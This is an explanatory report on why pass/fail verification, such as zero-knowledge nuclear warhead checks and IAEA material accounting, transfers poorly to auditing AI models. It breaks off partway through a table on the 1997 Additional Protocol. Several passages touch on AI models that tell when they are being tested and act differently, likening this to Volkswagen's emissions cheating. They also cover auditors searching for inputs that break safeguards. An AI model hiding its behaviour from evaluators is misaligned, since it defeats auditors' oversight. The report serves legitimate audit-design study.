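# Why pass/fail verification transfers poorly to AI safety auditing

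## What a pass/fail check is and what an audit is

Verification means checking whether a specific claim is true. Arms inspectors verify that an object due to be dismantled is a nuclear warhead. Companies that sell made-to-order DNA check orders against lists of dangerous sequences. Outside assessors try to verify what AI companies say about the safety of their models. In each case, someone has a secret, whether a bomb design, a research project or a commercial product, and won't reveal it just so an outsider can check it.

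*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that lets an inspector accept or reject an object from a few neutron counts without learning its design. The team tested it on uranium plates standing in for weapons. Some people hope for similar checks in AI. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) points to computing techniques that let one party run agreed code on its private data while the other party sees only the result. Harack thinks states and firms could use these techniques to prove that they follow rules. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) are more doubtful. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, they write that nuclear checks rest on physical measurements that trained experts can validate against objective standards, and that AI has no comparable method for finding harm before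 it happens.

If an inspector can confirm that a warhead is real without learning its design, why can't an auditor confirm that an AI model is safe without seeing inside it?

### Checks, audits and their errors

A pass/fail check tests one property, fixed in advance, and reports only yes or no. A laboratory testing urine for codeine, for example, looks only for that drug, so the result doesn't show what else may be wrong with the person.

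An audit is an outside assessment in which the auditor chooses what to investigate and judges what the findings mean. In a financial audit, for example, accountants from another firm read a company's confidential records, follow up on anything odd, and give an opinion on whether its published figures can be trusted. The standard ISO definition, which the European Union Agency for Railways reproduces, is looser and requires only a systematic, independent and documented process for gathering evidence and evaluating it against criteria. Under that definition, a company can audit itself, and an auditor can rely on a checklist alone.

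*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes verification from evaluation. Verification confirms a specific claim or property, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model. Evaluation measures or characterises a model, or the organisation that runs it. The paper defines an audit of a leading AI developer as a combination of the two, in which outsiders verify the developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards, "based on deep, secure access to non-public information". Because deep access is part of this definition, showing that audits need it requires evidence beyond the definition itself.

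Checks and audits can both make two kinds of error. A false pass clears something that should have failed. TIME reported in 2015 that undercover agents of the US Department of Homeland Security got weapons past airport screeners in 67 out of 70 tests. A false fail rejects something that should have passed. Garamone's *Service Members Should Avoid Foods With Poppy Seeds* reports that the Pentagon warned troops to avoid poppy seeds because some carry enough codeine to turn a urine test positive.

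In warhead inspection, a false pass would mean that a state dismantles a mock object and keeps the weapon at a secret location, the danger that *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (2026) describes. In AI testing, a false pass means that the auditor misses a dangerous capability, and a false fail means that the auditor overestimates what the model can do. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, call the first a false negative and the second a false positive.

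Human judgment does not eliminate false passes. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron before it collapsed. Enron was paying the firm $27 million for consulting and $25 million for audit work, and Brundage and colleagues treat this history as a warning to AI auditors.

### Four levels of access

A large language model consists mainly of numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. When the model processes text, each layer computes intermediate values called activations. The last layer produces a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the system picks one and repeats the process. An auditor may see all of this or only the output text.

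*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) takes the terms black-box, grey-box and white-box from software testing and adds outside-the-box access. Brundage and colleagues use the same four levels of access.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The ability to send inputs and read outputs | Run sets of test questions; write attacks by hand; search by trial for inputs that draw out harmful answers |
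| Grey-box | Black-box access plus some internal values, such as the probability of each word | Measure rare behaviour with far fewer runs; steer an attack by watching the probabilities move |
| White-box | Grey-box access plus weights, activations and architecture | Compute attacks instead of guessing them; read or alter activations; fine-tune the model to bring out dormant abilities |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, logs, documents, staff | Look for test questions in the training data; trace a fault to its origin; compare what the developer did with its own rules |

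Outside-the-box access is separate from the other levels because an auditor could read every internal memo and still have no more access to the model than a customer does.

Black-box access is weak because no auditor can cover every possible input, but it is still useful. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for it as the minimum because it gives concrete evidence about the particular system under audit, works however the system is built internally, and lets an auditor repeat a query as often as needed.

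Probabilities also help auditors detect rare outputs. Suppose a model gives a certain forbidden answer once in 1,000 tries on average. An auditor who asks 1,000 times still has a 37% chance (0.999 to the power of 1,000) of never seeing it. An auditor who can read the probability of each word can multiply the probabilities of the words in that answer to get its overall probability. This takes a single pass, but it covers only one exact wording.

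With white-box access, the auditor can also compute gradients, which show how a small change to the input would shift the output. A program can use these to search for an input that breaks the safeguards. The auditor can also train a probe, a small model that reads one property from another model's internal activations, which may pick up signs of lying that the text does not show. A third option is fine-tuning, a short round of further training. A model that refuses to explain how to make a weapon can look the same from outside as one that does not know how, and fine-tuning may reveal which one the auditor has.

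Training records change how an auditor interprets existing results. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4, which could draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for making figures in scientific documents. This looked impressive to people who didn't know about an online collection of animals drawn in TikZ, which may well have been in the training data.

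The boundaries between the levels are less clear than the table makes them look. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access. Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on the auditor's own data as grey-box access, and reserve white-box access for auditors who can also rewrite the formula that training optimises. Brundage and colleagues list custom fine-tuning under outside-the-box access. A reader told only that an auditor had "grey-box access" therefore does not know whether the auditor could fine-tune the model.

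White-box work also doesn't require the developer to give its weights away. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor can run any procedure on the model through an interface but cannot copy the weights. But Harack wrote in April 2026 that developers generally offer evaluators only black-box access, though there is growing discussion of embedded assessments, in which outsiders work inside the developer.

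### Why developers prefer to show little

The weights are the most valuable thing to steal. Bucknall and colleagues put the cost of training a leading model at tens of millions of dollars when they wrote. A thief who copies the weights gets the model without paying for the training, and without the filters and monitoring that surround the public product.

Developers also have trade secrets to protect. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms, including better architectures, were halving the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a rival who learns a design trick saves a lot of money. OpenAI left the architecture out of its GPT-4 technical report, giving competition as one reason. Training data is expensive to assemble and may contain users' private information. Companies have become more restrictive about data and architecture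 as competition has grown, according to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), although some developers, including DeepSeek, publish at least part of these details.

Audits can also expose dangerous information. To find out the worst that a model can do, an auditor wants a version without safeguards, but Charnock and colleagues point out that a malicious auditor could use that version to help with a cyberattack. Test transcripts may contain details about pathogens or working methods for getting round the safeguards. Auditors also have reason to withhold their tests, because a test of what a model knows about biological weapons can itself contain hazardous material, and a developer that sees it could train its model on the questions.

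Narrow access reduces these risks but doesn't remove them. Charnock and colleagues note that word probabilities can be enough to work out a model's internal dimensions. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) write in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that plain queries can be enough to extract training data or train a copycat model. Laws also limit access. Brundage and colleagues mention privacy statutes, trade-secret protection, and export controls that may bar foreign nationals from seeing certain information. They also mention the awkwardness of one auditor serving several competitors.

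Some motives for refusing access are less respectable. Bucknall and colleagues note that secrecy about training data can shield a company from copyright claims, and that a company may gain by showing auditors one version of a model and selling another. When lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google asserted that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues call this assertion unsubstantiated. Outsiders cannot tell from a refusal alone whether the developer fears theft or embarrassment.

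Researchers disagree about how much weight the security worries deserve. Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage them with confidentiality agreements, on-site work and accounts that expire. Goyal and colleagues, writing in November 2026, describe the conflict between auditors and companies as unresolved.

### When a yes or no is enough

Five conditions determine whether a pass/fail check is enough, though no standards body has issued them. They come from the same cases this report uses them to judge, which range from neutron measurements to AI audits, so a good fit with those cases is not independent proof that the list is right or complete.

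1. The parties can write the property down beforehand. "Contains codeine" qualifies. So does a neutron count within a window that treaty partners have negotiated in advance. Some claims about AI qualify as well, such as a ceiling on the computing power that went into a training run. "Safe" is harder, since it covers a good deal at once: Brundage and colleagues want auditors to consider deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social effects such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

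2. They agree on a reference or a rule to compare with. A warhead inspector can use a template, a reference item that both sides accept as genuine, perhaps because inspectors took it from a deployed weapon that they had picked at random. AI assessors often lack anything so firm. What counts as a dangerous capability, or as an acceptable level of risk, varies from one organisation to the next, and Brundage and colleagues find that the criteria for passing often go unstated.

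3. The inspector knows that the item under test is the item that matters. With a warhead the fear is a dummy. With an AI model it is a different version, and no one need intend the switch. Providers sometimes substitute a weaker model when their servers are overloaded, without telling the evaluator. Even the same weights can pose a different risk once the developer connects a new tool or loosens a filter. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an identifier that reveals nothing else about it, which would help with swapped models but not, by itself, with changed surroundings.

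4. The item behaves the same whether or not anyone is testing it. Uranium does. Volkswagen's diesel cars did not: their software detected an emissions test and turned the full controls on only while it lasted, and on the road the cars gave off nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal standard, as the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* records. The limit was clear and the measurement sound, and the cars still passed falsely. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* counts it as an advantage of black-box audits that their results are faithful to how the system would behave in practice. That holds only for a model without evaluation awareness, the ability to tell that it is being tested, or for one that has the ability and does not act on it.

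5. A yes or no is enough to decide what to do next. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 and allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by their neutron signatures, Fujimoto and Benz recount, and the treaty had already settled what followed from either answer. A decision to release an AI model or hold it back can have the same form. Repairing the model cannot, because a developer that hears only "fail" still has to find out what went wrong and where.

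## Checking a nuclear warhead without seeing its design

Inspectors could tell SS-20 missiles from SS-25s by their neutron readings, but they would have a harder job under a treaty that limited the warheads themselves. A state would present sealed containers, declare that each held a warhead due for dismantling, and expect credit for destroying the warheads. The inspectors would have to make sure that no container held a dummy.

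Researchers call the state that owns the items the host and the visiting party the inspector. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian, 2017) describes two ways a cheating host can build a fake. The host can replace a valuable material with a cheaper one of the same shape. For example, it can replace weapons-grade plutonium with reactor-grade plutonium, which has a different mix of isotopes (variants of an element with different numbers of neutrons). Or it can use the right materials in a useless form, such as rough slabs of plutonium instead of precisely machined shells.

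Radiation measurements can expose such fakes, but they would also show how much plutonium the warhead contains and how its parts fit together. Wellerstein (2016) writes in *Secrecy, verification, and purposeful ignorance* that few people suspect the United States and Russia of hiding big design secrets from each other, but there are still reasons not to share. An enemy who knew the exact composition might work out what dose of neutrons would disable the warhead, and inspectors from other countries might pick up ideas for their own bombs. US officials ran into this problem in the 1960s, in a series of tests called Cloudgap. The 1969 report, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads*, found that demonstrating the destruction of weapons in existing plants would reveal many classified details even with the least intrusive inspections.

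### Attributes, templates and the box in between

An attribute check tests whether an object has a few properties that the parties expect of a warhead, such as a minimum mass of plutonium. From 1996 to 2002, Russia, the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on such a check in the Trilateral Initiative. The check covered the presence of plutonium, its minimum mass and limits on its isotopes (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2012, *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*). Governments have preferred attribute checks partly because these checks need no secret reference object.

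A host who knows the thresholds also knows which cheats will pass. Suppose the check requires 2 kg of plutonium and the real warheads contain 4 kg. The host can remove almost half the plutonium from each warhead, and each will still pass. The list of attributes may also be incomplete, so an object that isn't a warhead could pass every test. Vavrek and colleagues point out that a better list is hard to negotiate because the attributes have to describe real warheads and may therefore be secret too.

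In a template comparison, the inspector checks a detailed radiation fingerprint of the test item against that of a reference warhead, rather than against fixed thresholds. This can distinguish one type of warhead from another and show that the host has removed material. But the fingerprint reveals even more than a plutonium mass does.

For both methods, engineers proposed an information barrier, which is electronics or software that takes the secret measurement, analyses it and shows the inspector only a green or a red light. The host worries that a hidden function will record the measurement for the inspector to retrieve. The inspector worries that the host, who usually has the barrier between inspections, has rigged it to always show green. Testing it on real warheads would not reveal this, because a working barrier would show green too. Vavrek and colleagues consider it exceedingly difficult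 to prove that a barrier has no such back door, and think that nobody may ever manage it.

### Preloading the answer

Glaser and his co-authors looked for a way to do without the barrier. They borrowed the zero-knowledge protocol from computer science, where Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff had introduced it in the 1980s. Glaser's group explains it with marbles. Alice has two bags with the same number of marbles and wants to prove this to Bob without telling him the number. Out of his sight, she prepares ten pairs of buckets. For each pair, she picks a large random number and puts that many marbles in both buckets. Bob picks nine pairs and counts them. If all nine match, Alice empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob counts again. If the totals match, the bags held the same number, unless Alice had put unequal numbers in that pair to hide a difference. She had only a one in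 ten chance of guessing which pair Bob would leave. Bob learns almost nothing about the number in the bags, because he doesn't know how many marbles were already in the last two buckets.

Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014), in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, apply this to warheads. The buckets become bubble detectors, glass tubes of gel full of tiny droplets that are ready to boil. A fast neutron that hits a droplet can turn it into a visible bubble, and the bubble stays until someone puts the gel under pressure. A tube therefore adds up its exposures without any electronics to hack or bug. An earlier paper, Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2013), in *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, sets out the procedure:

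1. The parties choose one or more templates, at random, from sites where the host has deployed its missiles. They seal the templates and the test items in containers and bring them to the inspection site.
2. They agree on a total number of bubbles per detector. This is the number that a detector would show if nothing stood between it and the neutron source.
3. The inspector announces the angles and detector positions that she wants to use.
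4. The host works out how many bubbles a genuine warhead would produce at each position. In private, he exposes each detector to neutrons until it holds the difference between that number and the agreed total. This is the preload, and he covers the detectors so that nobody can read it.
5. The inspector decides which preloaded detectors go with the template and which go with the test item.
6. The parties irradiate both objects and count the bubbles.

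For a genuine item,

preload + expected count = agreed total.

If the agreed total is 1,000, the expected count behind a thick part of the warhead, where few neutrons get through, might be 300, so the host preloads that detector with 700. Behind a thin part, the expected count might be 900, so he preloads 100. Every detector ends up at about 1,000, a number the inspector knew before she arrived.

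The totals vary a little because neutrons arrive at random. The standard deviation of such counts, a measure of their usual scatter, is the square root of the average, or 31.6 for an average of 1,000. Suppose a fake lets through enough neutrons for 400 bubbles where a real warhead would produce 300. The total is then 1,100, which is 100 ÷ 31.6, or about 3.2 standard deviations, too high. With a genuine item, a single detector would give a reading that high about once in 1,000 tries. One such reading isn't enough to accuse anyone, because the array that Glaser and colleagues simulated in 2013 has 367 detectors, and about three in ten genuine items would produce at least one. The parties therefore have to test the whole set of totals against the scatter they expect.

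The scatter could also reveal the secret. If the host put exactly 700 bubbles into a detector each time, only the other 300 would vary, and the totals would scatter by 17.3 (the square root of 300) instead of 31.6. With enough readings, an inspector could calculate the 300 from the scatter. So the preload has to vary at random too, around an average of 700. Then the average and the scatter are the same for every warhead design, and the inspector could have produced an equivalent list of numbers without access to the warhead.

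### Why the inspector assigns the detectors

The host could adjust the preload to compensate for the fake. If he knows the fake will produce 400 bubbles, he can preload 600 to bring the total to 1,000. The inspector's choice in step 5 is meant to prevent this. The host has to prepare two detectors for each position without knowing which will go with the template and which with the fake.

| Host's two preloads | Inspector's assignment | Total for the template (300) | Total for the fake (400) |
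|---|---|---|---|
| 700 and 700 | Either way | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| 600 and 600 | Either way | 900 | 1,000 |
| 700 and 600 | 700 to the template | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 700 and 600 | 600 to the template | 900 | 1,100 |

The fake passes in only one row of the table, and the host has a 50% chance of getting that row. If the parties repeat the test with fresh detectors, he has to get it every time. Five rounds reduce his chance of success to 1 in 32, provided that the inspector notices every mismatch. Glaser and Goldston (2015), in *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, put the inspector's confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five.

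Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, work out the odds for larger groups. Suppose there are *n* items, one of them a genuine reference, and the chance that a mismatched item and preload slip through is at most *β*. The host does best if all the other items are fakes and he prepares one preload for the reference and *n* − 1 for the fakes. The inspector gives the correct preload to the reference with probability 1/*n*, and then everything passes. Otherwise the host depends on the measurement missing the mismatch. His chance of escaping is therefore at most

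1/*n* + *β*(1 − 1/*n*).

With ten items and a *β* of 0.1, this gives 0.19. Philippe and colleagues think a 19% chance of success may be low enough to deter cheating, and a second independent round would bring it below 4%. A host who cheats also risks revealing secrets, because the protocol protects only honest hosts. Totals that miss the agreed number contain information about the preload, which is a negative image of the warhead.

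### Simulated fakes and metal cubes

Glaser and colleagues tested their 2014 proposal by simulating a 19-cm ball with rings of tungsten and other materials. Weapons laboratories use this ball, which contains no nuclear material, to calibrate imaging systems. Glaser and Goldston describe two of the simulated cheats, with an agreed total of 5,000. In one, the host replaced the tungsten rings with lead. In the other, the host removed 543 grams from one section of the outer ring, about 7% of the tungsten. Glaser and colleagues report that, in their calculations, the method could distinguish well between valid and altered objects.

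In the 2013 simulations of the lead substitution, Glaser and colleagues used an agreed total of 1,000 and set the threshold so that 5% of valid items would fail and get a second test. With 60 to 65 detectors, a simple test of how far the totals strayed from 1,000 missed fewer than 1% of the fakes. Other statistical tests needed up to 150 detectors to do as well. These results are good, but replacing all the tungsten is a crude way to cheat, and catching a subtler fake would take more detectors or longer exposures.

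Philippe and colleagues then built a small version, with seven detectors and a pattern of two-inch aluminium and steel cubes under a hood. They repeated each measurement ten times and added up the bubbles. The agreed total was 1,191. For each object, the table shows the probability that a genuine item would deviate at least as much.

| Object under the hood | Probability for a genuine item |
|---|---|
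| Same pattern as the reference | 0.47 |
| Pattern reversed left to right | Less than 10⁻¹⁶ |
| One steel cube added | Less than 10⁻¹⁶ |
| One steel cube removed | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 0.013 |

The last fake would fail if the parties had agreed to reject anything with a probability below 5%, and it would pass if the limit were 1%. The result is still a yes or no, but its meaning depends on a threshold that the two sides have to negotiate first. Philippe and colleagues recommend a tighter criterion or repeated tests for differences this small.

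### Telling isotopes apart

The fast neutrons used in these tests, at 14 million electronvolts, split uranium-235, the bomb material, about as readily as the much cheaper uranium-238. Vavrek and colleagues therefore object that the original protocol could not, by itself, be used to distinguish weapon materials from well-chosen substitutes. Slower neutrons may help. In simulations by Glaser and Goldston, neutrons with about a fiftieth of the energy made it possible to distinguish a plutonium sphere with 93.7% plutonium-239 from one with 81.2%.

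*Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues, 2016) describes another method, which uses nuclear resonance fluorescence. A nucleus absorbs photons at particular energies, which differ between isotopes, and then emits photons. A beam of photons passes through the warhead, where each isotope removes some of the photons at its own energies. The rest of the beam hits a foil that contains the same isotopes, and the foil emits photons at those energies. Detectors measure the foil's emission from behind lead shields that block their view of the warhead. The more uranium-235 the warhead contains, the fewer photons remain for the uranium-235 in the foil to absorb, so it emits fewer.

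The host keeps the make-up of the foil secret. In simplified form, the brightness at one energy is

*F* × e^(−*μD*),

where *D* is the thickness of the isotope in the warhead, *μ* is how strongly it absorbs photons at that energy, and *F* depends on the foil and the equipment. The inspector sees only the product. She can't work out *D* without knowing *F*. But if the parties use the same foil for the template and the test item, *F* cancels when she compares the two readings. Equal brightness means equal thickness, and a brighter foil suggests that the host has removed some of the isotope. To catch an object with the right materials in the wrong shape, the parties repeat the measurement from several angles.

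Vavrek and colleagues tested the method at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) with plates of depleted uranium, wrapped in aluminium foil and sandwiched between blocks of plastic that stood in for explosives. For the fakes, they replaced the uranium with lead of nearly the same mass per unit area. They measured each difference from the template in multiples of its statistical uncertainty. A second measurement of the genuine object differed by 1.7, mostly because the beam varied from day to day. Three all-lead fakes differed by 7.9, 9.8 and 10.7, and a fake with half its uranium replaced differed by 4.6. An alarm threshold of 3 would flag all four fakes but not the genuine object. The team also mentions 5 as suitable for parties that mainly want to avoid false alarms, but the half-lead fake would pass at that threshold.

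Measuring each object took about an hour. Real warheads are thicker, and their key isotopes give weaker signals, so the same equipment would need far longer. Vavrek and colleagues estimate that a dedicated facility costing about $5 million could check one uranium design in 15 to 20 minutes per angle and the hardest plutonium design in about five hours.

The extra sensitivity reduces secrecy somewhat. The MIT method isn't strictly zero-knowledge, because the inspector sees a whole spectrum instead of the flat set of totals that the neutron protocol would give her. Each isotope produces several lines, and an inspector who combined them might have enough equations to solve for the thickness. The host can prevent this by adding plates of warhead material to the beam without revealing their thickness. The inspector could then at most work out the combined thickness of warhead and plates. Vavrek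 and colleagues say that the background between the lines still needs a thorough analysis. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (Engel and Danagoulian, 2019) describes a later MIT technique that gets its isotope sensitivity from neutrons instead of photons.

### What if the template is a fake?

All these methods show only that a test item matches a template. If the template is an empty container, a perfect match shows that the test item is an empty container too. A panel organised by Sandia National Laboratories, which does research for the US nuclear weapons programme, raised this problem after studying the neutron protocol in September 2014 and saw no way round it. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues (2015) wrote in *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* that the protocol "essentially pushes the problem of warhead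 authentication elsewhere".

The usual way to get a genuine template is to take it from a deployed missile, at a launch site that the inspector picks at random and visits unannounced. To be likely to fool her, the host would have to put fakes on so many of its missiles that it disarmed part of its own deterrent. Princeton University's *PPPL and Princeton scientists developing novel system for verifying nuclear warheads* (2013) describes a variant that has no single template and instead measures a large set of items, including some the inspector has picked from deployed missiles. At least some of those will be real, so if all the items match, all of them are real.

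This argument is strong, but it depends on how states behave, which neutron counts can't confirm. It also covers only warheads of the same design as those on the missiles, so old models in storage would need their own reference. Vavrek and colleagues consider the problem open and say a complete solution will require classified knowledge of how a country's warheads move through its stockpile.

The neutron protocol requires a genuine template at every inspection, so the inspector must be sure that nobody has swapped it in the months or years between inspections. Test items need the same protection between measurement and dismantling, or the host could pass the check with a real warhead and then dismantle a dummy.

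Honest mistakes can also reveal the design. *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, a companion paper by Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, points out that a slightly misplaced warhead would no longer cancel its preload exactly, and the edges of its parts would begin to show in the totals. If the neutron source failed to run, the detectors would show only the preload, which is the image the host wanted to hide. Small errors could also add up over many inspections, even if every inspection ended in a pass. Inspectors will also want to see the equipment reject a fake, to be sure it works, but a rejection reveals part of the preload.

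There are partial remedies. The parties could shuffle the detectors before reading their counts, so that an unusual count can't be traced to a place in the warhead. Glaser and Goldston suggest that the inspector photograph the detectors but leave the film undeveloped while the host examines them in private. If the host agrees to release the detectors, the inspector then checks them against the photographs. Sandia has also developed a variant called CONFIDANTE, which Marleau told R&D World doesn't need to be preloaded with sensitive information.

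None of this helps find a warhead that the host never presents. Glaser and Goldston describe the search for covert warheads as a very important but separate task, outside their project. It requires inspections for undeclared activity.

### Treaties still count missiles

No arms control treaty has yet used a zero-knowledge warhead check. US–Russian treaties relied on satellites and, later, on declarations that each side checked through inspections with mostly simple measurements (Baker, 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*). The strongest of these arrangements had no known major failures, and they worked because missiles, submarines and bombers are large and fairly easy to count. New START, the last of these treaties, whose extension ran out in February 2026, capped deployed warheads at 1,550 a side, but it counted them by attributing a number of warheads to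 each delivery system (Perry and Zhukov, 2025, *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*).

The delay is partly technical. Universities can't test the methods on real warheads, so weapons laboratories would have to. Vavrek and colleagues, for example, had no warheads to measure and used depleted uranium instead. But politics matters at least as much. In her foreword to Pomper, Moon and colleagues (2024), *Nuclear Verification's Holy Grail*, the former US negotiator Rose Gottemoeller writes that Russia's war against Ukraine has made new nuclear limits a distant prospect.

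Perry and Zhukov propose a digital passport for every warhead to track its custody, which radiation measurements don't cover. Whenever the host country moves, services or dismantles a warhead, it adds an entry to the passport and sends the other side a commitment, a short code that fixes the content of the entry without revealing it. The host also sends a zero-knowledge proof that the change complies with the treaty, for example that the warhead hasn't gone to a forbidden location. From time to time, the other side can demand to see selected entries. If the host has altered an entry, it will no longer match its code. The system combines American and Russian cryptographic standards so that neither country has to rely on the other's.

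The proof shows that the records follow the rules, but it can't show that they are true. Perry and Zhukov answer that both countries already need accurate inventories for their own safety, and that keeping a second, false set of records would risk misplaced weapons and exposure by foreign intelligence. That argument seems fair for warheads already in the system, but it is weaker for a warhead that a state builds in secret and never records.

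### How the warhead check meets the five conditions

The parties can write the property down beforehand, although the property is "matches the template within an agreed tolerance" and not "is a nuclear warhead". The item also behaves the same whether or not anyone is testing it. The host can still cheat, but random assignment guards against that. For a single item, a yes or no is enough to decide whether to dismantle and count it, or to retest it and reject it if it fails again. The result doesn't show how many warheads the host has left.

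The agreed reference and the identity of the test item are less secure, because both depend on work outside the measurement. The reference is reliable only to the extent that the inspector has good reasons to trust the template. The test applies to the right item only if custody remains unbroken until the host has dismantled it. An inspector doesn't need to see the design, but she still needs to visit missile bases, choose warheads there and track the containers afterwards.

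## How nuclear inspectors moved beyond declared sites after Iraq

A warhead check covers only the objects that a state presents, but the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, also has to consider what a state might leave out. Countries without nuclear weapons that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, promise never to make them, and the agency has to find out whether they keep that promise. Until 1991 it did so mostly by checking each country's list of nuclear material. Then its inspectors discovered that Iraq, whose list had passed these checks, had a large secret weapons programme.

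### Counting material against the books

Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues (2010), in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, explain that governments built the system around nuclear material because they considered it the main obstacle to making a bomb. Each state declares what it has and where. Plant operators keep accounts and regularly measure their stock, and inspectors compare the accounts with measurements of their own. Seals and cameras help to show whether anyone has moved material between visits. The type of plant and the amount of material there determine how often inspectors come, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) explains. The basic sum is

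missing material = opening stock + deliveries − shipments − closing stock.

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 20 kg and ships 15 kg. It should have 105 kg left. If inspectors measure 102 kg, 3 kg is missing. That could be enough for a bomb. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's safeguards for achieving timely detection* gives an estimate of 3 to 6 kg of plutonium for a 20-kiloton weapon, depending on the builders' skill.

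A shortfall in a plant's nuclear material could also be a measuring error. If errors have a standard deviation of 1 kg, an alarm threshold of about 1.6 kg would produce false alarms at 5% of honest plants and detect a 3 kg theft about 91% of the time. At a plant with errors three times as large, keeping false alarms at 5% would require a threshold of 4.9 kg, which would detect the same theft only about 26% of the time. The agency therefore worked with four numbers. *IAEA Safeguards*, by Hibbs, Kuchinov and colleagues, lists them as the quantity that matters, the time allowed for detecting its loss, the probability of detection and the probability of a false alarm. Once experts had settled these, the result at each plant was close to a yes or no.

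For declared material, this worked. Rosenthal and colleagues report that no state had diverted a significant quantity of it under one of these agreements.

### What Iraq kept off the list

After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country without notice, read any document and ask to talk to anyone. They found that Iraq had been trying to design a weapon and to enrich uranium, which means raising its share of the isotope that bombs need. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of interviews from the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, former inspectors recall that every part of the programme had begun at Tuwaitha, a research centre south of Baghdad that the International Atomic Energy Agency already visited. The site had hundreds of buildings behind an earth bank at least 30 metres high. Before the war,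 inspectors had access to four locations there and came every April and November, so Iraq could use even the inspected buildings for other work between visits.

Material accounting had missed this because most of the secret work used material outside the accounts. Iraq declared the uranium concentrate it imported from Niger and Portugal and didn't misuse it. But it also produced more than 100 tons of its own concentrate, which wasn't pure enough for the usual reporting rules to apply, and processed it in a secret conversion plant.

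The agency's legal mandate was wider than its practice. Its agreements covered all nuclear material in a country, and it could request a special inspection of an undeclared place. But officials came to see such requests as confrontational and made them only when they had a compelling case. Pursuit's *Fixing the blind spot in nuclear inspections* describes the old system as something of a "gentleman's agreement", in which everyone assumed that a country planning to build weapons wouldn't bother to join the treaty. One veteran of the Iraq inspections told PNNL that open publications from the late 1980s contained clear signs of Iraq's interest in centrifuges, machines for enriching uranium. Rosenthal and colleagues note that some governments were blocking Iraq's secret purchases at the time but didn't share their evidence with the agency.

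Uncovering the programme took expertise that no measuring procedure or test written beforehand could have replaced. At Tarmiya, a plant that Iraq passed off as an ordinary factory, inspectors photographed two strange halls. A veteran of the wartime American bomb project recognised the layout from Oak Ridge, where the United States had enriched uranium. He said one hall was for enriching uranium to about 5% and the other for enriching it further, which Iraq later confirmed. The inspectors also had a centrifuge design with details that some of the world's best specialists couldn't reconcile. Iraq took two years to produce the man who understood it, and he cleared up the confusion in five minutes.

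### Correctness and completeness

Inspectors call a state's declaration correct if everything on it is where the state says it is, and complete if the state has left nothing out. In February 1992, the IAEA's Board of Governors, made up of member states, confirmed that the agency must provide assurance about both.

Inspectors can give a pass/fail verdict on whether a declaration is correct because it lists a finite set of items, and they know what to count, where to count it and how large a discrepancy matters. To check whether the declaration is complete, they have to look for undeclared activity in the rest of the country. Finding one secret plant proves that the declaration is incomplete, but a search that finds nothing only makes a hidden programme less likely. Suppose analysts put the chance of such a programme at 10% and believe that their search would find it 70% of the time. If they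 find nothing, the chance falls to about 3% (0.03 ÷ 0.93). The 10% and the 70% are judgments, and so is the decision that 3% is low enough.

Measurements can still expose an omission. In 1992, North Korea told the agency that it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium in a single campaign, but samples from the plant indicated several campaigns. The United States then supplied satellite images of two disguised structures nearby that looked like stores for radioactive waste. Inspectors needed access to the waste to work out how much plutonium North Korea had left out of its declaration, but North Korea refused. Rosenthal and colleagues consider this a success for detection, although the Security Council couldn't make North Korea comply.

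### What the 1997 protocol added

In May 1997, the Board approved the Model Additional Protocol, a standard text that a state can accept on top of its existing agreement. Together with a 1992 rule change, it addressed several weaknesses that Iraq had exploited.

| What Iraq could do | What changed |
|---|---|
| Use uninspected buildings at a declared site | Inspectors can enter every building on the site |
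| Process uranium too impure for the usual accounts | States report on uranium from the mine onwards |
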